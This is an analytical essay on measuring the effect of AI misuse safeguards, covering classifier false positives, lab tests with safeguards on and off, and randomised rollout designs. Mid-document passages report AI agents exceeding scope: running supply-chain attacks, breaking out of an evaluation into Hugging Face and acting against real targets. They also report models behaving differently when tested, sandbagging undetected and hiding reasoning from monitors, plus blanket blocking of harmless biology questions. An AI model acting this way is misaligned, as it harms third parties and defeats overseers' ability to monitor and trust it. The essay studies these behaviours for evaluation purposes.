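Fallback counts also miss safeguards that do not switch users to another model. One example was the covert limit on AI research that Anthropic withdrew a day after launch. The company estimated, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

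Even for visible safeguards, the count can vary by product. Anthropic says on its page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that most of its apps reroute flagged requests automatically, but API customers have to set up rerouting themselves. An evaluator who counts only rerouted requests could therefore miss requests blocked on the API.

In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

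The 85% drop applies only to biology fallbacks, so its effect on the total depends on what share of a product's fallbacks concern biology. In a hypothetical chat app where that share is 60%, the total would fall by 51%. In a hypothetical coding tool where it is 5%, the total would fall by about 4%, so users of the two products would have quite different impressions of the same update.

In August, Anthropic said the 85% reduction was in biology-related fallbacks in general, but in September it said the reduction was in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks, 900 from harmless elementary questions and 100 from research questions that the new classifier still blocks. An 85% reduction in all biology fallbacks would leave 150. An 85% reduction in only the harmless elementary ones would leave 135 of those plus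 the 100 from research questions, for a total of 235, which is a 76.5% reduction overall.

Neither version gives the number of dangerous requests that the new classifier lets through. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both beneficial and harmful uses, but didn't publish a rate. An evaluator needs that rate as well as the false positive rate, because switching the classifier off would also eliminate false positives.

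The model that answers blocked biology questions also changed, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. If Opus 5 gives better answers, each fallback reduces the quality of the user's answer less than before, and comparing the numbers of fallbacks would understate the improvement.

### When a rule change looks like better accuracy

In September, Anthropic claimed that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives than before. It attributed part of the improvement to a new rule that let people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them.

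Once Anthropic allowed people to search for vulnerabilities, a block that had been intentional in August could count as a false positive in September. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had divided cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find was high-risk, and the classifier was supposed to block it. Finding easier ones was low-risk, but the classifier still blocked many of these requests to reduce the chance of missing something worse.

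A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the safeguards intervene on 100 requests in August, of which 40 are for finding vulnerabilities, 30 are for exploits and 30 are ordinary coding requests that the classifier has misread. In September, users make the same requests. The new rule allows all 40 vulnerability requests, while the classifier still blocks the 30 for exploits and misreads only 10 of the coding requests.

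| Method of counting | August | September | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All interventions** | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| **False positives under the August rules** | 30 | 10 | 67% |
| **False positives under the September rules** | 70 | 10 | 86% |

Under the August rules, the developer would also have to report that the safeguards had missed 40 requests they were supposed to block. The classifier became more accurate on the 30 coding requests, but the other 40 got through because the developer decided to allow them. That may well have been a good decision, since people who defend networks also need to find vulnerabilities. An evaluator can separate the effect of that decision from changes in accuracy by scoring the requests from both periods under both sets of rules.

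The 60% figure is ambiguous in two more ways. Anthropic applies it to false positives in its summary, but in the detailed account it tells users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct blocks, so they needn't fall by the same percentage as false positives. The baseline is also unclear. For biology, Anthropic compares the new safeguards with those at launch, but for cyber it compares them with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably include the classifier added in July. If that classifier's extra false positives raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would reduce them to 60, which is 40% below the level at launch.

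### Changes in who uses the model

When a developer opens a new access tier, the overall rate of harmful completions can rise even if the rate falls in every group of users. For example, a first stage might have 900,000 sessions by vetted partners, who obtain 1 harmful completion per 100,000 sessions, and 100,000 sessions by paying customers, who obtain 10 per 100,000. The overall rate is 1.9 per 100,000. In the second stage, better safeguards halve the rate in both groups, but partners now account for 1 million sessions and customers for 9 million. The overall rate rises to 4.55 per 100,000, and an evaluator who saw only the overall rates would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had failed.

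Statisticians correct for this by standardisation, applying the new rates to the old mix of users. With 90% of sessions from partners and 10% from customers, the second-stage rates give an overall rate of 0.95 per 100,000, half the original 1.9. But the method requires an earlier rate for each group. If the public first gets access in the second stage, there is no earlier public rate, and the evaluator can compare only the partners.

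A group labeled "paying customers" can also change while the label stays the same. Anthropic initially planned to include Fable 5 in several subscription plans for two weeks at no extra cost and then charge for it separately. Subscribers who try a model because it costs nothing extra are likely to use it differently from those on the same plan who pay for each task.

Safeguards can change the mix of sessions by driving users away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Suppose that security specialists account for 100 of every 1,000 sessions and trigger the safeguards in 30% of those sessions, while everyone else triggers the safeguards in 2% of theirs. The overall rate is 4.8%. If the specialists move half their work to a competitor, the rate falls to about 3.5%, which the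 developer could mistake for an improvement even though the classifier is just as likely to block a given request.

### Misuse that moves to other models

People who want to misuse a model can also move to a competitor's, where the original developer can't count what they do. Suppose a new safeguard stops 80 people from getting one harmful completion each, but 60 of them try another company's model and half of those succeed. The developer would record 80 fewer harmful completions, but the total across all models would fall by only 50.

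How far this happens depends on what other models can do. The US government's order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that its own Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the Amazon report, but if its tests are right, a user blocked by the July classifier had many other ways to do those tasks. A user blocked from a task that only a Mythos-class model can do would not have those alternatives.

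A more capable or cheaper model may also attract people who were already misusing another one, so the developer's count can rise without any increase in overall harm. Counting incidents across all of a developer's models would show misuse moving between them, but not to or from competitors' models.

### What developers' misuse reports count

Developers' misuse reports are the main public source on incidents, and they have most of the problems described so far. Anthropic presented its August 2025 report as "several recent examples" of misuse. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, contains case studies from operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose which cases to describe in both reports, so the number of cases isn't an estimate of how often misuse occurs.

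The cases Anthropic finds also depend on where it looks and who alerts it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse, lists the team's sources as detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. If a partner starts sending more tips, the company may find more cases even if its users and models haven't changed.

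The study of 832 banned accounts comes closer to a count, but it still needs a denominator. Dividing by the number of active accounts would give the rate of bans, and dividing by the number of accounts investigated would give the share of investigations that led to a ban. Neither rate would show how many violations Anthropic missed. A ban is evidence that someone broke the rules but doesn't show that the model helped them, so the figure may include many failed attempts.

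Counts can also differ depending on whether the unit is an account or a case. Anthropic has said that distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers, often involves thousands of fake accounts. One such operation could therefore involve more accounts than the 832 in the cyber study, yet count as a single case in a misuse report.

Incident reports are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. One well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and the details may help a developer repair it, but showing that a safeguard works takes much more evidence.

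The cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Effective safeguards on Fable 5 could explain this, but so could timing, because the public had access to Fable 5 for only about nine weeks of the period covered and investigations take time. Some people may also have chosen an older model because it was cheaper or less closely guarded. The rule of three doesn't apply here because the report is a selection of cases, not a complete record of n independent sessions.

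The fallback could also have kept Fable 5 out of the report. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, Opus answered instead. If that answer was harmful, the incident could have been recorded as misuse of Opus, even though the person responsible had been using Fable 5.

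## Laboratory tests with safeguards switched on and off

When a release adds two safeguards at once, a developer can use laboratory tests to find out what would have happened with only one, which can't be worked out from the release's counts. The developer sends the same requests to several copies of the system, each with different safeguards switched on, and scores the answers. Because the requests stay the same, any difference in the scores beyond chance comes from the safeguards.

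### A factorial test of three safeguards

Suppose a developer wants to test refusal training, a classifier that reads requests and a classifier that reads answers. Each can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or arms. A full factorial test runs all eight. To switch off refusal training, the developer uses a version of the model that never had it. Here are invented results for 1,000 harmful requests sent to every arm, with the number of harmful completions in each:

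| | No refusal training | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| **No classifier** | 800 | 400 |
| **Request classifier** | 200 | 120 |
| **Answer classifier** | 240 | 140 |
| **Both classifiers** | 80 | 60 |

The main effect of a safeguard is its average effect across all on/off combinations of the others. The request classifier removes 600 harmful completions when it is the only safeguard, 280 alongside refusal training, 160 alongside the answer classifier and 80 alongside both. Its main effect is the average of these, 280. The same calculation gives 250 for the answer classifier and 150 for refusal training.

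Like a Shapley value, a main effect is an average, and it may not equal the effect of any actual decision. For a developer deciding whether to drop the request classifier from a product with all three safeguards, the relevant figure is 80, not 280.

The table also gives the interactions. Without refusal training, the classifiers remove 600 and 560 separately, or 1,160 in total, but only 720 together, so their interaction is 440. With refusal training, it is 280 + 260 − 340 = 200. The average of these two figures, 320, is the two-way interaction between the classifiers, and the difference, 240, is the three-way interaction. The difference arises because refusal training leaves fewer harmful answers for both classifiers to catch. Statistics programs often divide these interactions by two or four, so readers need to check which definition a program uses.

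A half-size test runs only four arms, with each safeguard on in two and off in two. One option is to run each safeguard alone and then all three together, which gives 400, 200, 240 and 60 harmful completions. The arms with refusal training on (400 and 60) average 230, and those with it off (200 and 240) average 220. The developer would conclude that refusal training adds 10 harmful completions, although the full test shows that it removes 150 on average.

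The half-size test goes wrong because it can't separate the effect of refusal training from the interaction between the two classifiers. It adds half of the 320 to the −150, giving +10. This problem is likely to be common, because safeguards that catch the same requests have large interactions. Measuring effects as percentages reduces the problem, since the safeguards interact less on that scale. With geometric averages, the half-size test shows a 29% reduction from refusal training, compared with 40% in the full test.

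With three safeguards, the full test is usually the better choice, because a half-size test saves only four arms and automated requests take little effort. Half-size tests make more sense when people have to write the attacks or when there are more safeguards. With five safeguards, a well-chosen half of the 32 arms mixes each safeguard's main effect only with the interaction among the other four, which is often small.

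The developer should also send harmless requests to every arm. Otherwise, a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

### Adding safeguards in sequence

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested four of the eight on/off combinations of three safeguards: refusal training, a request classifier and an answer classifier. They trained the classifiers on examples that a language model had generated from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. They then tested each configuration on a random sample of the prompts that testers had used to attack an early version of the system. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% after refusal training. Adding the request classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

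The team added the safeguards in a fixed order, so the reduction attributed to each one again depends on its place in the sequence. The request classifier removed 12 percentage points and the answer classifier removed 1.5, but the answer classifier might have removed most of the 14 if the team had added it first.

The 16% for an unprotected model looks surprisingly low. Sharma and colleagues suggested that testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards, so even an unprotected model often gave answers that didn't count as harmful. In a separate test, the team used only attacks that had worked on an unprotected model. Against refusal training alone, these attacks succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 14% in the first test. With classifiers, fewer than 5% succeeded. The two tests also used different versions of the model and different grading rules, but the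 choice of attacks alone could account for much of the gap between 14% and 86%.

An automated grader checked each answer for technical details that an unprotected model would give. In the first test, an attack succeeded if the answer had at least half as much detail as the unprotected model's. Some testers scored well by getting very long answers, which happened to contain more of those details. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

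### Testing models without their safeguards

A model may give few harmful answers because it refuses harmful requests or because it lacks the knowledge to answer them. If it lacks the knowledge, a more capable successor with the same safeguards could be dangerous. FAR.AI, a research organisation, therefore wants developers to report tests from before and after they add safeguards, which it calls mitigations.

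*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested four models released in 2024. The FAR.AI team had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 55% and 45% of the knowledge questions correctly.

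Since GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge, the difference in compliance probably reflects their safeguards. But the comparison doesn't show how much GPT-4o's safeguards reduced its compliance. If it would have complied with 90% of the requests without them, the safeguards lowered compliance by 40 percentage points, but if it would have complied with 55%, they lowered it by only 5. Bowen and colleagues called GPT-4o a serious concern because it exceeded limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, but they chose those limits only as an illustration.

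The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can ask developers to switch safeguards off. In a test published on 28 September 2026, AISI gave OpenAI models a security exercise in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked software outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's cyber classifiers were off. If the same was true of the older models, the differences come from the models and not from their classifiers.

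These figures don't show which product is safer with its classifiers on. If Astra's classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks and Sol's stopped 70%, the rates would be about 1.5% for Astra and 1.9% for Sol. Astra would then be the safer product, even though its rate without classifiers is higher. AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but that isn't a measurement of how often they succeed.

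The test conditions also affected the results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The older models never asked. Repeating the test with a reply that refused permission would show how many attacks depended on the vague answer. Unclear instructions can't explain every attack, because Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

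OpenAI's test ranked the models in the opposite order from AISI's. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Both sets of results may be accurate, because the tasks and instructions differed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a favourable result, but neither its figure nor AISI's higher one measures how often Astra exceeds its scope in general.

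In a later test, AISI disabled the models' safeguards and had them try to take over part of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. If every model had the same advantages, these problems cast more doubt on the 100% success rates than on the ranking.

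Switching safeguards off can also be dangerous. In one exercise, AISI tested seven models over 122 runs with their cyber classifiers off and internet access on, to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A full factorial test always includes an arm with no safeguards, so it needs an environment the model can't get out of.

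### Two checks of Fable 5

An evaluator can also give the same tasks to other models to test what a release adds to the help already available elsewhere. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with the tasks that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Anthropic reported that the other models could do these tasks, but did not report how often they succeeded or how much help they had. If Fable 5 succeeded in nine out of ten attempts and an older model in two, both could do the task, but Fable 5 would save an attacker a lot of time. The task is also easier for a model that has been shown the faulty part of a program than for one that has to search the whole program.

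The check covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that their technique had exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models. To rule out that the technique exposes such abilities on other tasks, Anthropic would need to try it on tasks that the weaker models can't do. Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks on how far they take users beyond existing tools, and also on how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack needs and how easily others could find the technique.

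The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return made it possible to compare two sets of safeguards on the same model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict came without figures, and it doesn't show whether the new set was better because it applies to both.

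Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the technique Amazon's researchers used in over 99% of cases. But it had trained the classifier to block that behaviour, so the figure is weak evidence about other techniques. It also gave no figure for the old safeguards or for the increase in false positives that it acknowledged. To estimate the effect of the new classifier, an evaluator would need to test both versions on the same requests, including attacks that Anthropic hadn't used in training, and compare the shares of harmful and harmless requests that each version blocks.

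### Shadow running

A developer can estimate a classifier's false positives before they affect users by running it in shadow mode, where the classifier scores live traffic and the developer records its decisions without acting on them. A set of test requests can't show how often the classifier would interrupt ordinary users.

The developer can also run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic. Suppose that out of 1 million requests, the old classifier flags 800 and the new one flags 500, with 400 flagged by both. They disagree on 500 requests, of which 400 were flagged only by the old classifier and 100 only by the new one. Reviewers can compare their accuracy by reading just those 500 disagreements, since any mistakes on the other requests are the same for both.

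In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of Anthropic's classifiers this way on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. A first check, which takes little computing power, examined the model's internal activity in every exchange and passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of requests. It needed 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers, partly because so little traffic reached the second classifier.

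The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compared their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, which implies a reduction of 87%. But in their own comparison, the previous generation had a rate of 0.073%, which implies a reduction of only 32%. Two intermediate versions had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

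The 0.38% figure also has limitations. It is the increase in refusals, in percentage points, across 5,000 conversations sampled from live traffic, or about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers in that test covered only chemical weapons and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Testers had spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a different system, an early prototype that would have refused about 44% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore showed that the prototype withstood long human testing and that the later system was practical to use, but they did not show both for the same system.

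Shadow running can't show how people would react to a block. In live use, someone whose request is blocked may give up or try different wording, but in shadow mode the conversation continues, so it includes some messages the user wouldn't have sent after a block. Counting only the first flag in each conversation excludes those messages, but it still misses the new attempts that a real block would provoke.

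### From test results to live use

Human testers change their requests when they are blocked, so different systems don't receive the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack four generations of classifiers. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the oldest and 1 in 198,000 attempts against the newest, a 73% reduction in the rate. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. Attempts by the same tester aren't independent, so chance could have played an even larger part.

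Other things changed along with the classifiers. The oldest classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newest protected Sonnet 4.5, and the team changed the target questions and the rewards for testers partway through the series. When comparing the first two generations of classifiers, the team argued that the choice of protected model mattered little. Even so, the 73% is the combined effect of several changes, even though it comes from a laboratory.

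Keeping the requests fixed can also make a comparison unfair. In one jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompts came from attack programs that had targeted earlier OpenAI models. Those models were bound to do badly on the prompts, as OpenAI acknowledged, so the test exaggerates Astra's advantage. OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attack program that it hadn't used in Astra's training. This helps show whether Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't make the comparison with older models fairer.

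The success rate of a single attempt is also a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can do. If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. OpenAI accounts for persistence in another test, which uses an attack program that changes its approach based on the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

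Evaluators have to combine laboratory success rates with the mix and number of live requests. Suppose 1% of biology attacks and 20% of hacking attacks get past a classifier. A test with equal numbers of each would give an overall success rate of 10.5%, but if 90% of live attacks concerned hacking and the rest biology, the rate would be 18.1%. Shadow running can help estimate the mix. Neither laboratory tests nor shadow running can show how many people would stop trying once the classifier took effect. An access limit is even harder to test in a laboratory, because it works mainly by changing who sends the requests.

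Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Help Net Security reported that AISI named this as the main limitation of its supply chain results. Suppose a model attempts a prohibited action in 20% of live tasks but only 4% of test tasks, because it recognises many of the tests. A classifier that stops 90% of these attempts would reduce the rate of completed prohibited actions by 3.6 percentage points in the laboratory and by 18 in live use. Laboratory tests could also overstate the reduction if a model takes more risks because it has worked out that nothing in the simulation is real.

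Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When the company pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection.

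## Randomised rollouts

In a randomised rollout, the developer switches a safeguard on for some live accounts, chosen by chance, and leaves it off for the rest. This can show how real users react to the safeguard, which laboratory tests can't. Software companies call this an A/B test, and many already use such tests for gradual releases. According to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), they raise the share of traffic that gets a new version step by step until it reaches 100%. A developer could do the same in a staged release by picking the accounts for each step at random.

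### Why random assignment works when everything else is changing

Suppose a developer opens a new stage and, on the same day, tightens its usage policy and adds identity checks for everyone. It also applies a new classifier to a random half of the accounts from that day. A week later, a newspaper publishes a working jailbreak. Harmful completions fall from 40 to 10 per 100,000 sessions in the half with the classifier, and from 40 to 16 in the other half. Both halves had the same policy and identity checks, and the jailbreak was available to both, so the classifier removed the additional 6 per 100,000. The developer can work this out without knowing what caused the fall of 24 in the other half.

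However, the estimate holds only while those other changes are in place. The 10 and the 16 come from the earlier example of a classifier and an access limit, in which the classifier would have removed 20 without the limit. To learn both numbers, the developer would have to randomise the identity checks separately.

The evaluator also has to compare accounts over the same period. Suppose a classifier has no effect. In the first week, 10% of traffic has it and everyone's rate is 20. In the second week, 90% of traffic has it, and a jailbreak has raised everyone's rate to 40. If both weeks have equal traffic and the evaluator pools them, the rate is 38 with the classifier and 22 without it, so the classifier appears to cause harm. Comparing the groups within each week correctly shows no effect. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) warned that changing a live experiment can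 easily lead to wrong conclusions, and raising the share of traffic is one such change.

### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old settings for a while after everyone else has moved to the new ones. LinkedIn used one to evaluate an initiative of more than 100 experiments over several months. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) reported that 2% of members got none of the new versions, which let the company estimate the initiative's overall impact, a package effect. To estimate a component effect, a developer would hold back one change and give the group all the others.

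Of the four kinds of change between stages, policy is the one a holdback group isolates best, because a developer can apply policies, including the automated safeguards, account by account. A holdback group can also isolate changes to existing users' access rules, such as usage limits. It works less well for the admission of new users, because people without access have no sessions on the model to compare. A developer can't withhold testing from some of its users, but it can withhold a repair that resulted from testing. It also can't assign user behaviour, but changes in behaviour that the safeguard didn't cause should be the same in both groups apart from chance.

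Holdback groups can run for too long or not long enough. *SQR* (2018), which sets out LinkedIn's rules for gradual releases, observed that companies end most long-term holdbacks without having learned anything. It recommended them only where users' responses are likely to change over time, for instance because users need time to discover a feature. Changes to safeguards often meet this condition. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) pointed out that a test may miss an improvement at first if users have learned from the old model not to ask certain questions. Biologists who found in June that Fable 5 blocked their questions may not have tried again for weeks after Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August.

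### How many sessions a test needs

Harmful completions are rare, so a test needs a lot of sessions to detect a change in them. If p1 is the rate without the safeguard and p2 the rate with it, the approximate number of sessions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a safeguard with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size. To detect a drop from 5 to 2.5 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions, each group needs about 940,000 independent sessions. On average, the group without the safeguard would have 47 harmful completions and the group with it would have about 24.

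Detecting smaller effects takes many more sessions. A fall of a quarter, from 5 to 3.75, takes about 4.4 million per group. If reviewers find only 20% of harmful completions, detecting a halving takes 4.7 million. False positives are much easier to study because they are more common. About 900 sessions per group are enough to detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% in the share of harmless sessions that a classifier interrupts. A developer could therefore learn how much a safeguard inconveniences ordinary users long before it learns how much harm the safeguard prevents.

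Reviewers also need to catch the same share of each group's harmful completions, so they shouldn't rely on the classifier being tested to choose what they read. If the classifier runs in shadow mode in the holdback group, flagging requests without blocking them, and reviewers read only what it flags, they will find harmful completions in that group. In the other group, the classifier will have blocked the requests it flagged, so reviewers will find almost no harmful completions, however many it missed.

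The sessions are rarely independent, because a developer has to randomise users rather than sessions. Otherwise, someone whose request the classifier blocked could start a new session and find the classifier switched off. Statisticians allow for the similarity between one user's sessions by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sessions per user, and ρ is the intracluster correlation, which is 0 if a user's sessions are no more alike than sessions from different users and 1 if a user's sessions are all identical. With 20 sessions per user and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and each group needs about 1.8 million sessions. If the developer randomises organisations with 10,000 sessions each, even a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 101. Each group would need 95 million sessions from about 9,500 organisations,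 whereas Project Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations in total.

If everyone who obtains harmful completions obtains ten, the 47 completions in the group without the safeguard come from about five people. Chance could easily put seven such people in one group and three in the other.

Small holdback groups also lengthen a test. With 2% of users held back, detecting the same halving takes about 630,000 independent sessions in the holdback group and 31 million among everyone else. Fewer people go without the safeguard than with an even split, but the developer needs about 17 times as much traffic in total.

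### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, organisations start with the old setting and cross to the new one in random order until all of them have it. The design suits a developer that plans to give every organisation the new setting but can't or won't do so on one day. Here is an invented example in which the new setting always removes 4 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions, while the rate under the old setting falls by 4 each month for unrelated reasons. Bold figures are for organisations with the new setting:

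| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 20 | **12** | **8** | **4** |
| **Group B** | 20 | 16 | **8** | **4** |
| **Group C** | 20 | 16 | 12 | **4** |

The bold figures average 6.7 and the others average 17.3, so a simple comparison suggests that the new setting lowered the rate by 10.7. This overstates the effect because most of the figures for the new setting come from later months, when rates were lower anyway. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, a guide to reporting these trials, noted that they are among the few randomised trials that create confounding by design, and asked researchers to report whether and how they adjusted for time.

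*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between vertical and horizontal comparisons. A vertical comparison compares organisations with and without the new setting in the same month. In the example, this gives the correct effect of 4 in both month 2 (16 − 12) and month 3 (12 − 8). A horizontal comparison follows one organisation over time. For group A it gives 20 − 12 = 8, half of which is the general decline. Most analyses combine the two and adjust for time. Months 1 and 4 add little because every organisation has the same setting, so Hargreaves and colleagues advised relying mainly on the months in between.

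Their article also described a dispute about trials of Ebola vaccines. Some researchers favoured a stepped wedge, but others objected that changes in the disease's spread and in people's precautions would make it hard to tell whether a vaccine worked. A developer would have a similar difficulty if new jailbreaks spread quickly during the trial. However, a stepped wedge may need fewer organisations than an ordinary trial when they are large or differ greatly from each other, because each organisation serves partly as its own comparison.

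The random order is essential to the vertical comparison. If a developer admits its most trusted customers first, they will differ from those still waiting in more than the setting. Researchers still sometimes give up randomisation. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a plan for a trial in hospital wards whose investigators had considered a random order and rejected it for ethical and logistical reasons.

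A stepped wedge is the most natural of the four designs for isolating the effect of access, because a staged release already widens access to one group of organisations after another. But the evaluator needs an outcome that can also occur in organisations still waiting for access. Their harmful completions on the new model are zero by definition, so the evaluator would have to count harmful completions across all the developer's models, or measure something like the number of security flaws each organisation has repaired. The design can also isolate the effect of a policy that applies to whole organisations, such as a rule on data retention, but not the effects of testing or user behaviour. If each organisation receives a new classifier together with access, the trial measures only their combined effect.

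### Switchbacks

Some safeguards work across the whole service. For example, a monitoring system that looks for one attack spread over thousands of accounts can't work properly if it covers only half of them. In a switchback experiment, the developer turns such a safeguard on for everyone in some time blocks and off for everyone in others, then compares the blocks. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) mentions a 1941 forerunner in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured how much milk they gave.

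The main difficulty is carryover, when the effect of one block continues into the next. Suppose the rate of harmful completions would be 30 with a classifier always off and 10 with it always on. During a switchback, some people whose requests the classifier blocks on Monday stay away on Tuesday, when it is off, so Tuesday's rate is only 20. The switchback then shows an effect of 10 instead of 20. A common remedy is to discard the data from the start of each block, known as the burn-in period. In the model used in the 2022 paper, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of its length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as long, compared with four times as long in an ordinary experiment, where the error shrinks with the square root.

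A switchback also has less data than it seems to because, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out, it can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. A service with a million sessions a day that switches daily for eight weeks has 56 million sessions but only 56 assignments. Shorter blocks would give more assignments but also more carryover.

Switchbacks can isolate the effects of automated safeguards that a developer can turn on and off without telling anyone. They work poorly for published rules, because users can't be expected to follow them only on alternate days, and for access, because people keep what they learned from the model after they lose access to it. They can't isolate the effect of testing, and they miss any change in user behaviour that takes longer than a block. A determined attacker could also keep trying until the safeguard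 is off, even if random timing makes the schedule harder to predict.

### Encouragement designs

Developers can't always randomly assign the safeguard they want to study. In an encouragement design, they randomise who is invited to use it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether verifying users' identities reduces harmful completions, but doesn't want to force existing users to verify. It sends a reminder to a random half of them. Of the users sent the reminder, 40% verify, and the group's rate is 17 harmful completions per 100,000 sessions. Of the users not sent it, 10% verify, and the group's rate is 20 per 100,000.

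Both rates include everyone in the group, whether they verified or not. The reminder lowered the rate by 3 per 100,000 sessions and raised the share of verified users by 30 percentage points. If the users who verified because of the reminder are as active as everyone else, verification lowered their rate by an estimated 3 / 0.30 = 10 per 100,000 sessions. Statisticians call this ratio the Wald estimator. Comparing verified with unverified users directly would be misleading, because people who verify willingly were probably already less likely to misuse the model.

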